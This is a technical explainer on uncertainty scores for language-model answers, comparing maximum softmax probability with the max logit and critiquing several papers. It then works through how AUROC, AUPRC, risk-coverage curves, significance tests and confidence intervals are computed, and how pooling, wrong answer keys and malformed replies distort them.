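Users of language models often rescale the logits by setting a temperature $T$. The model divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token and a high one spreads it out.

Dividing every Max Logit by the same positive number never changes their order. The MSP is less stable. With only two possible tokens, it depends on a single gap and always rises with it, so the ranking is safe. With three or more, temperature changes how much the number of rivals matters compared with how close they are. Compare a question that has one rival at a gap of 1 with a question that has three rivals at a gap of 2:

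| Temperature | MSP with one rival at gap 1 | MSP with three rivals at gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The order flips at a temperature of about 0.91. At very low temperatures, the MSP ranks questions almost entirely by the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. At very high temperatures, it ranks them by the average gap between the highest logit and those of all other tokens, including thousands that are implausible as answers.

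The MSP ranking depends on the temperature, and a temperature of 1 need not be the best for finding mistakes. It is a reasonable starting point because the training loss was computed at that temperature, though later fine-tuning may weaken this reason.

### The argument from similar classes

The best-known argument for the Max Logit comes from image recognition. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, wanted to detect images unlike anything in a classifier's training data. They noticed that classifiers with hundreds of categories often have several that look alike. When a dog could be either of two similar breeds, a classifier may split its probability between them. The MSP is then low, as if the image were unfamiliar, even though the training data included many such dogs. The top logit can stay high because a high logit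 for the other breed doesn't reduce it.

Their results support the argument, at least on average. The figures are AUROCs, in percent, for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones:

| Training images | Categories | MSP | Max Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.08 | 90.22 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Places365 | 365 | 76.0 | 85.8 |

The number of categories doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the gain was much larger with 365 categories than with 1,000. Much of the Places365 gain came from one set of computer-generated blobs, on which the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. Without the blobs, the average AUROC would have risen from about 77% to about 83%.

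*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) makes a related argument for using the log-sum-exp itself as the score. It derives the same link between the log MSP, the maximum logit and the log-sum-exp, and illustrates it with two images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar image an MSP of 1.0 and a log-sum-exp of 11.19. It gave an image from SVHN, a set of house numbers, an MSP of 0.99 and a log-sum-exp of 7.11. When the MSP is this close to 1, the maximum logit nearly equals the log-sum-exp, so it would have separated the two images too. Cross-entropy doesn't force the level of the logits to mean anything, but in some networks the level does differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as it did for this one pair.

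I don't think the argument carries over to multiple-choice questions, though, because the task is different. When a classifier splits its probability between two dog breeds, the split is a false alarm if we are checking whether it has seen dogs before, but a useful warning if we are checking whether it has named the right breed. Multiple-choice questions are like the second case. Only one letter can be correct, so when a language model divides its probability between B and C, the more probability C has, the less we should trust B.

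Sometimes the rival token represents the same answer, such as the same letter with a space in front. It can then lower the MSP even though no other answer has become more likely, while the Max Logit need not fall. Adding up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing can fix this without using logits.

### The argument from strength of evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, compare two hypothetical language models. One has seen a question 3 times in training, once with each of the answers a, b and c. The other has seen it 3,000 times, with the same three answers equally often. Both should give each answer a probability of about a third, but the second model has much more evidence for those probabilities. Ma and colleagues claim that the size of the logits reflects this "strength of evidence" and that the softmax removes it.

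The MSP can be low on an open question because the question has many correct answers. Llama 2, for example, gave its top token a probability of only 0.377 when asked to name a president. A score that could distinguish this case from a lack of knowledge would be valuable for free-text answers.

However, nothing in the training loss makes the logits grow with the number of encounters. Once the three answers have a third of the probability each, logits of 5 fit the data as well as logits of 50, as long as all the other logits shift by the same amount. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that logits of 20 and 18 lead to the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 30 and 28. But they argue that cross-entropy still constrains the size of the logits during training. To show this, they rewrite the loss as the sum of two parts. One has the form of a loss from "evidential" learning,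 a method that treats a network's outputs as amounts of evidence, and they describe the other as a constraint on the logits.

The rewriting is correct algebra, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Here are both parts for their own example, if the first token is the correct one:

| Logits | Evidential part | Remaining part | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.644 | −0.517 | 0.127 |
| 30, 28 | 0.660 | −0.533 | 0.127 |

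Adding 10 to every logit raises one part of the cross-entropy by 0.016 and lowers the other by 0.016. The changes cancel because a common shift leaves cross-entropy unchanged. Training follows the gradient of the total, and Kim's calculation shows that this gradient has no component along a common shift. A z-loss would constrain the overall level of the logits, but it pulls every question towards the same log-sum-exp, so it tends to remove differences in "evidence" instead of recording them.

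The same problem affects the score that Ma and colleagues build, which they call LogTokU. It takes the $K$ largest logits and measures the model's lack of knowledge as

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the $k$-th largest logit. For logits of 20 and 18 this is 0.050, and for 30 and 28 it is 0.033. The model's supposed ignorance has fallen by a third, without a change in any probability.

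A score can work even if the argument for it fails, and LogTokU did well in Ma and colleagues' tests. On free-text answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it had AUROCs between 69.7% and 79.8% across six Llama models, 2.4 to 7.5 points above the best competing method for each model. But LogTokU multiplies EU by a second term that measures how evenly the logits are spread, so we can't tell from these results how much the level of the logits contributed. Ma and colleagues also didn't include the Max Logit in the comparison.

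Another of their experiments used EU alone. The models labelled the emotions in tweets and had to decide when to add a second label. EU gave the best scores for all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 points. The comparison with probability is hard to interpret, because the probability rule added a second label when the model's top probability was high, which is when the runner-up has the least support. EU is also awkward for multiple choice because it averages over the largest logits, so raising the logit of a wrong option makes the model look more knowledgeable.

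In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeat the idea that softmax removes the absolute scale of the evidence, despite the faulty derivation. They say the earlier paper gave mathematical evidence for logits, and they apply its formulas to a small model trained to imitate a commercial one. If the level of the logits does reflect knowledge, the small model's level would depend on its own training, and could differ from the commercial model's even if both produced the same words.

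### What the maximum logit leaves out

For multiple choice, the more important objection to the Max Logit is that it ignores the other options. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) raise this objection for image recognition in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, writing that the score "completely disregards" the remaining logits. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that familiar and unfamiliar images often had similar mean logits, but familiar images had a higher top logit and lower logits for the other classes.

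Liang and colleagues also think that softmax loses useful information about magnitude, so they don't conclude that the MSP is best. They propose LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and the others. Taken over all classes, LogitGap is the centred Max Logit multiplied by a constant, so it ranks answers exactly as the Max Logit does in a model with centred output embeddings. The MSP's ranking approaches this same ranking at very high temperatures. Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap does at least as well as the softmax score once the temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This threshold is 6 for four options and about 200,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply to an MSP computed at a temperature of 1.

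In practice they average over only the few largest logits, because unlikely classes add noise. A multiple-choice version could use the gaps between the chosen letter's logit and those of the other three. This score would account for the other letters and would stay the same if every logit shifted by the same amount. It could be computed from the letters' log-probabilities alone.

The Max Logit of 20 in the near tie would be the same if the other three letters had logits of 5, but the answer would then be far more likely to be correct. Max Logit doesn't reflect this difference. Whether the level of the logits makes up for that is an empirical question, and the MSP had the higher average AUROC in 10 of the 13 open models that Plaut and colleagues tested.

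## What does AUROC measure, and how is it calculated?

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against using a simpler measure, the share of answers a detector classifies correctly at a chosen threshold, when one class is much larger than the other. In tests by Plaut and colleagues, GPT-4o got 96.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, so a detector that labelled every answer as correct would be 96.3% accurate without finding a mistake. Its AUROC would be 50%, because every pair of answers would tie.

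### Drawing the ROC curve

Take the correct answers as the positive class. For a threshold $t$, accept every answer whose score is at least $t$, and compute two fractions, the true positive rate and the false positive rate:

$$\text{TPR}(t) = \frac{\text{correct answers accepted}}{\text{all correct answers}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(t) = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

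The ROC curve plots the first against the second as the threshold falls from above the highest score to the lowest.

Suppose a model's five correct answers score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and its three wrong answers score 0.93, 0.70 and 0.55. Lowering the threshold past one answer at a time gives these points:

| Threshold | Answer at this score | True positive rate | False positive rate |
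|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.99 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | right | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.93 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | right | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each correct answer moves the curve up by a fifth, and each wrong answer moves it right by a third. The area under the curve is made up of three strips, one per wrong answer, with heights of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. Each strip is a third wide, so the total area is 2.2 divided by 3, or 73%.

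If a score ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, the curve would rise straight to the top left corner and then run right, giving an area of 100%. A score unrelated to correctness produces a curve near the diagonal, with an area of about 50%.

### Counting pairs

The height of each strip is the share of correct answers that outscore that wrong answer. Averaging the heights is therefore the same as comparing every correct answer with every wrong one. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, give the formula for medical tests. With $n_+$ correct answers scoring $s_i$ and $n_-$ wrong answers scoring $w_j$, it becomes

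$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i=1}^{n_+} \sum_{j=1}^{n_-} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_i > w_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = w_j] \right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The example has 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. Two correct answers score higher than the wrong answer at 0.93, four score higher than the one at 0.70, and all five score higher than the one at 0.55. The correct answer therefore has the higher score in 11 of the 15 pairs, or 73% again.

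If the wrong answer at 0.93 scored 0.95 instead, it would tie with a correct answer. Only one correct answer would then score above it, and the tied pair would count as half, giving 10.5 pairs out of 15, or 70%. The tied answers cross the threshold together, so the curve moves diagonally up and to the right, cutting a rectangle in half.

Software can avoid comparing every pair by sorting the answers from lowest to highest score, adding up the ranks of the correct ones, and subtracting $n_+(n_+ + 1)/2$. In the original example, the correct answers have ranks 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which sum to 26, and subtracting 15 leaves 11. This method saves many comparisons for GPT-4o's ARC-Challenge answers, which form about 240,000 pairs.

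To interpret AUROC values, Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a scale that they call debatable and imprecise: 90 to 100% is excellent, 80 to 90% is good, 70 to 80% is fair, 60 to 70% is poor, and anything lower is a failure.

### What leaves AUROC unchanged

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. For example, the MSP and its logarithm have the same AUROC. Rounding can change the AUROC because it isn't strictly increasing and can turn different scores into ties.

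Temperature changes and label-set normalisation can reorder questions, so they can change the AUROC of the MSP.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the share of correct answers, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If we replace every wrong answer in the example with ten copies of it, 110 of 150 pairs are in order, which is still 73%. This condition rarely holds exactly in practice. For example, replacing easy questions with hard ones adds wrong answers, but it probably also changes how confident the model is when it is right.

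It makes no difference which class we call positive, either. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that if we treat errors as positive and reverse the sign of every score, each pair that was in order stays in order. (Reversing the signs without swapping the classes would turn 73% into 27%.)

### What AUROC doesn't measure

AUROC does not measure calibration. A model that scored every right answer 0.002 and every wrong one 0.001 would have an AUROC of 100%.

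It also doesn't determine how well a score works at a particular threshold. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and two confidence scores can each take only two values, high and low:

| | Right answers scored high | Wrong answers scored high | AUROC | Error rate among high-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 75% | 11% |
| Score B | 40 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 75% | 0% |

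A threshold on score A can remove half the mistakes without losing any correct answers. A threshold on score B can select 40 answers that are all correct, but B can't separate the other 40 correct answers from the mistakes. B is better for someone who can't tolerate errors, and A is better for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible. The two scores have equal AUROCs despite this difference because the area averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would use.

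AUROC doesn't measure how many questions the model gets right. GPT-4o's MSP had nearly the same AUROC on ARC-Challenge (88.4%) as on HellaSwag (87.9%), but the model got 3.7% of the ARC-Challenge questions wrong and 11.6% of the HellaSwag questions wrong.

A model's AUROC can rise when its accuracy falls. Suppose the correct answer that scored 0.60 in the first example had been wrong, with the same score. Accuracy would fall from five out of eight to four out of eight. But the AUROC would rise from 73% to 87.5%, because that low score would now belong to a wrong answer and 14 of the 16 pairs would be in order. A comparison of AUROCs between models should therefore include their accuracies.

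### Precision-recall curves

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. A common way to estimate the area under this curve, known as AUPR or AUPRC, is to average the precision at each correct answer's score. In the example with eight answers, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, and their average is 85%.

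The AUPRC depends on the share of correct answers. A random score would have an AUPRC of about 62.5% here, because five of the eight answers are correct. The AUPRC also depends on which class is positive. It falls to 72% when errors are the positive class, against a chance level of 37.5%, while the AUROC remains 73%. The two AUPRCs can differ much more than this. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an AUROC of 97%, and its AUPRC was 100% for correct answers and 48% for errors, compared with 98% and 1.7% for random scores.

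Researchers disagree about which measure is better when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that people misread ROC curves in that situation. For example, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of 2,590 ARC-Challenge questions correctly, leaving about 96 errors. A threshold that caught 80% of the errors while flagging only 20% of the correct answers would look respectable on an ROC curve. But it would flag 77 errors and 499 correct answers, so its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, would be only 13%.

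McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the more general claim that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models on imbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often make this claim without a citation, or cite papers that don't argue for it. Their own case starts from two formulas. If $t$ is the score of a random correct answer, then

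$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{wrong}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

The second formula divides the false positive rate by the share of all answers above the threshold. That share is small at high thresholds, so the formula penalizes wrong answers with high scores more heavily.

For example, among the eight answers, a wrong answer ranks directly above a correct one in two places (0.93 above 0.90, and 0.70 above 0.60). Swapping either pair raises the AUROC to 12 out of 15, or 80%. But swapping the upper pair raises the AUPRC by 5.0 points, while swapping the lower pair raises it by only 2.4. When errors are the positive class, the lower swap raises the AUPRC more, by 11.1 points compared with 3.3 for the upper swap.

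McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how the scores will be used. Mistakes with high scores should get extra weight if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one. If nobody has decided how to use the scores, there is no reason to weight some mistakes more than others, and AUROC is the natural choice.

They also found that AUPRC can favour some groups over others. They simulated two groups, with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly changed the scores in whatever way most improved the overall AUPRC. The ranking improved mainly within the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment it got worse within the 1% group. On real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar positive rates. On an exam that covers many subjects, if errors are the positive class, a method tuned for AUPRC might improve mostly in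 the subjects where the model is wrong most often.

Saito and Rehmsmeier's advice is still good for anyone who has to review flagged answers, because their workload depends on precision. That doesn't mean AUPRC measures ranking quality better than AUROC.

### Risk-coverage curves

A system that declines to answer when its score is low trades the number of answers against their quality. The risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits El-Yaniv and a co-author with introducing the curve in 2010. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, the selective risk is 0% if the system gives only its two most confident answers, 33% if it gives three, 20% if it gives five, and 37.5% if it gives all eight.

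The last point on the curve is the model's overall error rate, so the curve depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking. It is therefore more informative than an ROC curve for choosing between complete systems, but less suitable for comparing confidence scores across models of different ability.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) shows that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives too much weight to a few very confident mistakes. AURC averages the error rates for the top answer, the top two, the top three, and so on. A mistake ranked first raises all of these rates, adding 1 to the first, 1/2 to the second and 1/3 to the third. Among 1,000 answers, it therefore adds about 11 times as much to the area as a mistake in the middle of the ranking.

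Traub and colleagues compared two methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the other had the better AURC. A handful of very confident mistakes among the first method's 446 were enough to reverse the comparison, and the images involved were ambiguous or mislabelled.

Their remedy is to divide the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. The area under the resulting curve, which they call AUGRC, is the rate of undetected mistakes averaged over all levels of coverage. A mistake in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For right-or-wrong answers, the area follows from the AUROC and the accuracy $a$:

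$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Lower values are better. The first term is the part of the AUGRC that comes from ranking answers badly, and the second is the part that would remain with a perfect ranking. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 0.5% on ARC-Challenge and 1.9% on HellaSwag, so the AUGRC is about four times as high on HellaSwag even though the two AUROCs are similar. The AUGRC also worsens, as it should, when the low-confidence answer at 0.60 becomes wrong, rising from 13.3% to 15.6%.

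When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of the datasets. AUROC remains the right metric for the narrower question of whether a score separates right from wrong answers, and a reader who has both the AUROC and the accuracy can use the formula to calculate the AUGRC.

### Testing against chance

An AUROC above 50% may be luck, especially with few answers. The usual check is the Mann-Whitney U test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. Its statistic $U$ is the number of correctly ordered pairs, with ties as half, so

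$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{U}{n_+ n_-}$$

If the score were unrelated to correctness, every arrangement of right and wrong answers in the ranking would be equally likely. Eight answers with three mistakes have 56 possible arrangements, and 11 of these put 11 or more of the 15 pairs in order, so such a score would reach an AUROC of 73% or better about 20% of the time. The two-sided p-value, which also counts results equally far below 50%, is 39%, and eight answers are far too few to support any conclusion.

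Plaut and colleagues ran this test 280 times, once for every available combination of model, dataset, prompt wording and score. At the usual threshold of 0.05, if every score were useless, 280 tests would produce about 14 significant results by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/280, or about 0.00018. They rounded this down to 0.0001, which limits the chance of even one false positive among the 280 tests to at most 2.8%.

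The correction doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because all 15 models answered the same questions, and for the open models the MSP and the Max Logit came from the same replies. The answers within each test must still be independent of each other. Plaut and colleagues consider this condition met because they sampled the questions at random.

A score can have a tiny p-value and still be of little use. Plaut and colleagues used 6,000 questions from WinoGrande, in which the model has to work out which person or thing a blank in a sentence refers to. With that many questions, an AUROC only about 3 points from 50% could pass their significance threshold. Mixtral 8x7B's Max Logit passed under both prompt wordings with an average AUROC of 54.4%, which would hardly help anyone find mistakes.

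Passing doesn't always mean that the AUROC is above 50%, either. Yi 34B's Max Logit also passed under both wordings, but its average was 50.7%. Two results at least 3 points above 50% would average at least 53%. If the published figures are right, one of the two must have been well below 50%, meaning that the model's wrong answers tended to have higher logits under that wording.

The test's null hypothesis is that correct and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores, which is a stronger condition than an AUROC of 50%. If half the wrong answers scored above all the correct ones and half below, the AUROC would be 50% even though the distributions differed greatly. In such cases, the p-value can be inaccurate.

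### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is more informative than a test against 50%, because it gives a range of plausible values for the AUROC. *powerROC* (2025), which describes a tool for planning sample sizes, relies on the estimate being approximately normally distributed in large samples, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The methods differ in how they estimate the standard error. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) describes DeLong's method as the default choice. It has three steps:

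1. For each wrong answer, compute the share of correct answers that score higher, and take the variance of these shares, $v_-$.
2. For each correct answer, compute the share of wrong answers that score lower, and take the variance of these shares, $v_+$.
3. Divide each variance by the size of its class and add the results:

$$\text{Var}(\text{AUROC}) = \frac{v_-}{n_-} + \frac{v_+}{n_+}$$

Ties count as half in both shares. For the eight answers, the standard error is 0.22, and the interval runs from 31% to 116%. This interval is wide, and its upper end is impossible because an AUROC can't exceed 100%. Cho and colleagues caution that intervals of this type are unsuitable for small samples and for values near the extremes.

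The formula also shows why the scarcer class limits the precision. GPT-4o gave about 2,494 correct answers and 96 wrong ones on ARC-Challenge, so the first term has a denominator of 96 and usually dominates. Adding more correct answers, even a very large number, would barely reduce that term.

Hanley and McNeil's method needs only the AUROC and the sizes of the two classes, so it is useful for checking published results. In its simplest form, it assumes that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution. For GPT-4o's AUROC of 88.4%, Cho and colleagues' version of the method gives an interval of ±2.3 points. Making the errors the positive class widens the interval to ±4.4 points, even though the AUROC stays the same. A modification by Newcombe treats the classes symmetrically and gives ±3.5 points.

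So the uncertainty is about ±2 points at best, and may be twice as large. The two Hanley-McNeil results differ because they imply different amounts of variation among the wrong answers. The standard deviation of the shares in DeLong's first step is about 0.10 in one case and 0.22 in the other. If most of GPT-4o's errors had low scores but a few had very high scores, the wider interval would be closer to the truth. DeLong's method would show which interval is closer, but it needs the individual scores.

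Accurate models therefore tend to have imprecise AUROCs. Llama 3.0 8B got about 655 of the same questions wrong, and the Hanley-McNeil intervals for its AUROC of 81.8% are only ±1.6 and ±2.1 points. Halving GPT-4o's interval would require about four times as many errors, or some 10,400 questions at the same accuracy, which is more than ARC-Challenge contains.

The bootstrap makes no assumptions about the shape of the distributions. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the answers, with replacement, computes the AUROC, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Since each sample has an AUROC between 0 and 100%, the interval can't extend past those limits. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), a study of breast cancer screening, drew 2,000 such samples, resampling the positive and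 negative cases separately, and checked the result against DeLong's interval. Separate resampling keeps the number of errors fixed, which helps when there are few, but no amount of resampling can make up for having only 96 errors.

Comparing two scores on the same answers requires a different calculation, because their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. A question that is hard to rank by MSP, for example, may also be hard to rank by Max Logit. The difference between the AUROCs can therefore be estimated more precisely than either AUROC alone, and two overlapping intervals don't show that the scores perform equally well. DeLong's method also estimates how strongly the two AUROCs vary together, and the mammography researchers used it to compare models on the same test images. Plaut and colleagues tested whether each score's AUROC differed from 50%, but didn't test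 the two AUROCs against each other, so we can't tell from their p-values whether the MSP's lead over the Max Logit in a given model is more than chance.

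## What can make an AUROC misleading?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, and it narrows as the sample grows. But the way researchers group and grade the answers can also make a worthless score look useful or a good one look mediocre, and adding more questions doesn't fix that.

### Pooling datasets

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 50 of 100 hard ones. Its confidence score is worthless within each set, with an AUROC of 50%, but every score in the easy set is higher than every score in the hard set. Together, the 140 right and 60 wrong answers form 8,400 pairs:

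| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy set | easy set | 900 | 450 |
| hard set | hard set | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| easy set | hard set | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| hard set | easy set | 500 | 0 |

That makes 6,200 pairs in order, or 74%. A score with only two values, one for easy questions and one for hard ones, would also reach 74%.

Pooling can also make a good score look poor. If the score separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly within each set, but every score on the hard set was higher than every score on the easy set, only 3,900 of the 8,400 pairs (46%) would be in the correct order.

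A system that faces the same mixture of questions would make fewer mistakes by declining the hard ones, so the pooled AUROC of 74% has some use. But it doesn't show that the model's confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones among similar questions.

Plaut and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each dataset and prompt wording, then averaged them with equal weight. They did this because, they said, pooling would give too little weight to small datasets such as TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions against 6,000 for the largest datasets. But the noisiest AUROC then counts as much as the others. An average can also hide large differences. For example, Yi 34B's MSP AUROC averages 63.8%, but it is 71.8% on HellaSwag and 49.2% on WinoGrande.

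Averaging over datasets doesn't remove the effect within a dataset. MMLU has 57 subjects, and a model whose MSP is higher in its strong subjects gets a higher AUROC for the same reason as in the table. An AUROC could be computed for each subject, but 6,000 questions leave only about 105 per subject, and GPT-4o would get about 17 of those wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

Some benchmark questions have a wrong official answer. When a model answers one of them correctly, the grader counts a mistake. This matters most for accurate models, because they make few real mistakes. If a model is right on 97% of 1,000 questions and 3% of the official answers are wrong, the model makes 30 real mistakes and the grader also counts about 29 of its right answers as mistakes, so about half of its apparent mistakes are right answers.

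Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what grading errors do to the AUROC if they are unrelated to the confidence score. Let $a$ be the share of apparently right answers that really are right, and $b$ the share of apparently wrong answers that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

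In the example, $a$ is almost 1 and $b$ is about 0.5, so a true AUROC of 90% is measured as about 70%. Half of the apparent mistakes rank like real mistakes, and the other half rank like correct answers, so the measured AUROC is the average of 90% and 50%.

In the next table, the true AUROC stays at 90% and the share of wrong keys stays at 3%. We assume that a wrong answer matches a wrong key one time in three.

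| True accuracy | Apparent mistakes that are right answers | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 88% |
| 80% | 11% | 86% |
| 90% | 21% | 81% |
| 97% | 49% | 70% |
| 99% | 75% | 60% |

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the measured AUROC when random grading errors occur with probability $p$: the true AUROC times $(1 - 2p)$, plus $p$. With 3% errors, the formula lowers an AUROC of 90% to 88%, whatever the model's accuracy. It holds if grading errors are equally common among answers graded right and answers graded wrong, which is roughly the case in the first row of the table. For a very accurate model, it greatly understates how much grading errors lower the AUROC.

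For one model's answers, $a$ and $b$ are the same whether we rank by MSP or by Max Logit, so random errors in the answer key shrink the gap between the two AUROCs but don't reverse it, except by chance in small samples. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because these errors lower the more accurate model's AUROC more. Plaut and colleagues found that more accurate models had higher AUROCs, so random key errors can't explain their result and may have weakened it.

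*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for MMLU's error rate. Fourteen experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and the paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, still cites this figure. The figure includes unclear questions, unclear options, and questions with no right option or several, as well as wrong answer keys, so the share of questions with wrong keys must be lower.

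The Jais developers also audited a version of MMLU in Arabic dialects. They removed 6.0% of its questions, 48% of them because of errors in the official answer. Those errors affected about 2.9% of all questions, and some may have come from translation. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 MMLU questions to the expert labels of Gema and colleagues, and only 9 of them (2.4%) had any flaw. At a rate of 6.49% we would expect about 24, so the matched questions are probably not typical of MMLU. A 3% rate of wrong answer keys is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

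If 3% of the answer keys are wrong at random, GPT-4o's measured AUROC of 85.2% on MMLU, where its measured accuracy was 84.0%, corresponds to a true AUROC of about 92%. On ARC-Challenge, where GPT-4o had a measured accuracy of 96.3% and an AUROC of 88.4%, the same correction gives an impossible AUROC of more than 100%. If more than about 0.9% of the ARC-Challenge keys were wrong at random, even a confidence score that perfectly separated correct from incorrect answers couldn't have reached 88.4%. Either ARC-Challenge has fewer wrong keys than that, or they mostly affect questions on which GPT-4o had low confidence.

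The second possibility matters because the formula fails when key errors are related to confidence. In the 1,000-question example, the measured AUROC would be about 46% if the 29 wrong keys all fell on the model's most confident right answers, and about 96% if they all fell on its least confident right answers. The second figure would be inflated because the model's low confidence in those answers would count as detecting mistakes it never made.

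Real benchmarks probably contain both errors that lower AUROC and errors that raise it. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the questions they checked in MMLU's Virology subject. Many of the wrong answer keys were on fairly simple questions, where a good model is likely to be confident, and marking its confident correct answers wrong lowers AUROC. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the whole subject but 93% on the questions without errors, which moved it from 16th place to 1st. Ambiguous questions are likely to raise AUROC, since a model may split its probability between two defensible options and then be marked wrong.

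Models may also have memorised wrong answer keys. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, and they suggest memorisation as a reason. A memorised wrong answer would have a high MSP and be marked correct, which would raise the AUROC.

Reading through a model's most confident mistakes can help find wrong answer keys, and so can comparing the answers of many models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compared 114 models on seven benchmarks and found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42 to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, were on images flagged as mislabelled. That is close to the half in the example, but in ImageNet-Hard the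 cause is a very high rate of wrong labels.

### Replies in the wrong format

A wrong key changes only the grade. An unreadable reply, which counts as wrong and scores zero, changes the grade and the score together. If a share $u$ of the wrong answers is unreadable, and the AUROC on the readable replies is $A$, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = u + (1 - u)A$$

After Plaut and colleagues removed the newline that led to Falcon 7B's empty replies, the model's AUROC for the MSP was 52.5%. They don't report the AUROC from before the change. If half of the model's wrong answers had been empty then, the AUROC would have been 76% by the formula, slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.6%. Yet Falcon 7B answered only 29.4% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options.

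Plaut and colleagues considered removing the newline from every model's prompt or dropping Falcon 7B, but they removed it only from Falcon 7B's prompt and disclosed the change. Computing the AUROC with and without unreadable replies would show how much those replies change the score for each of the other models.

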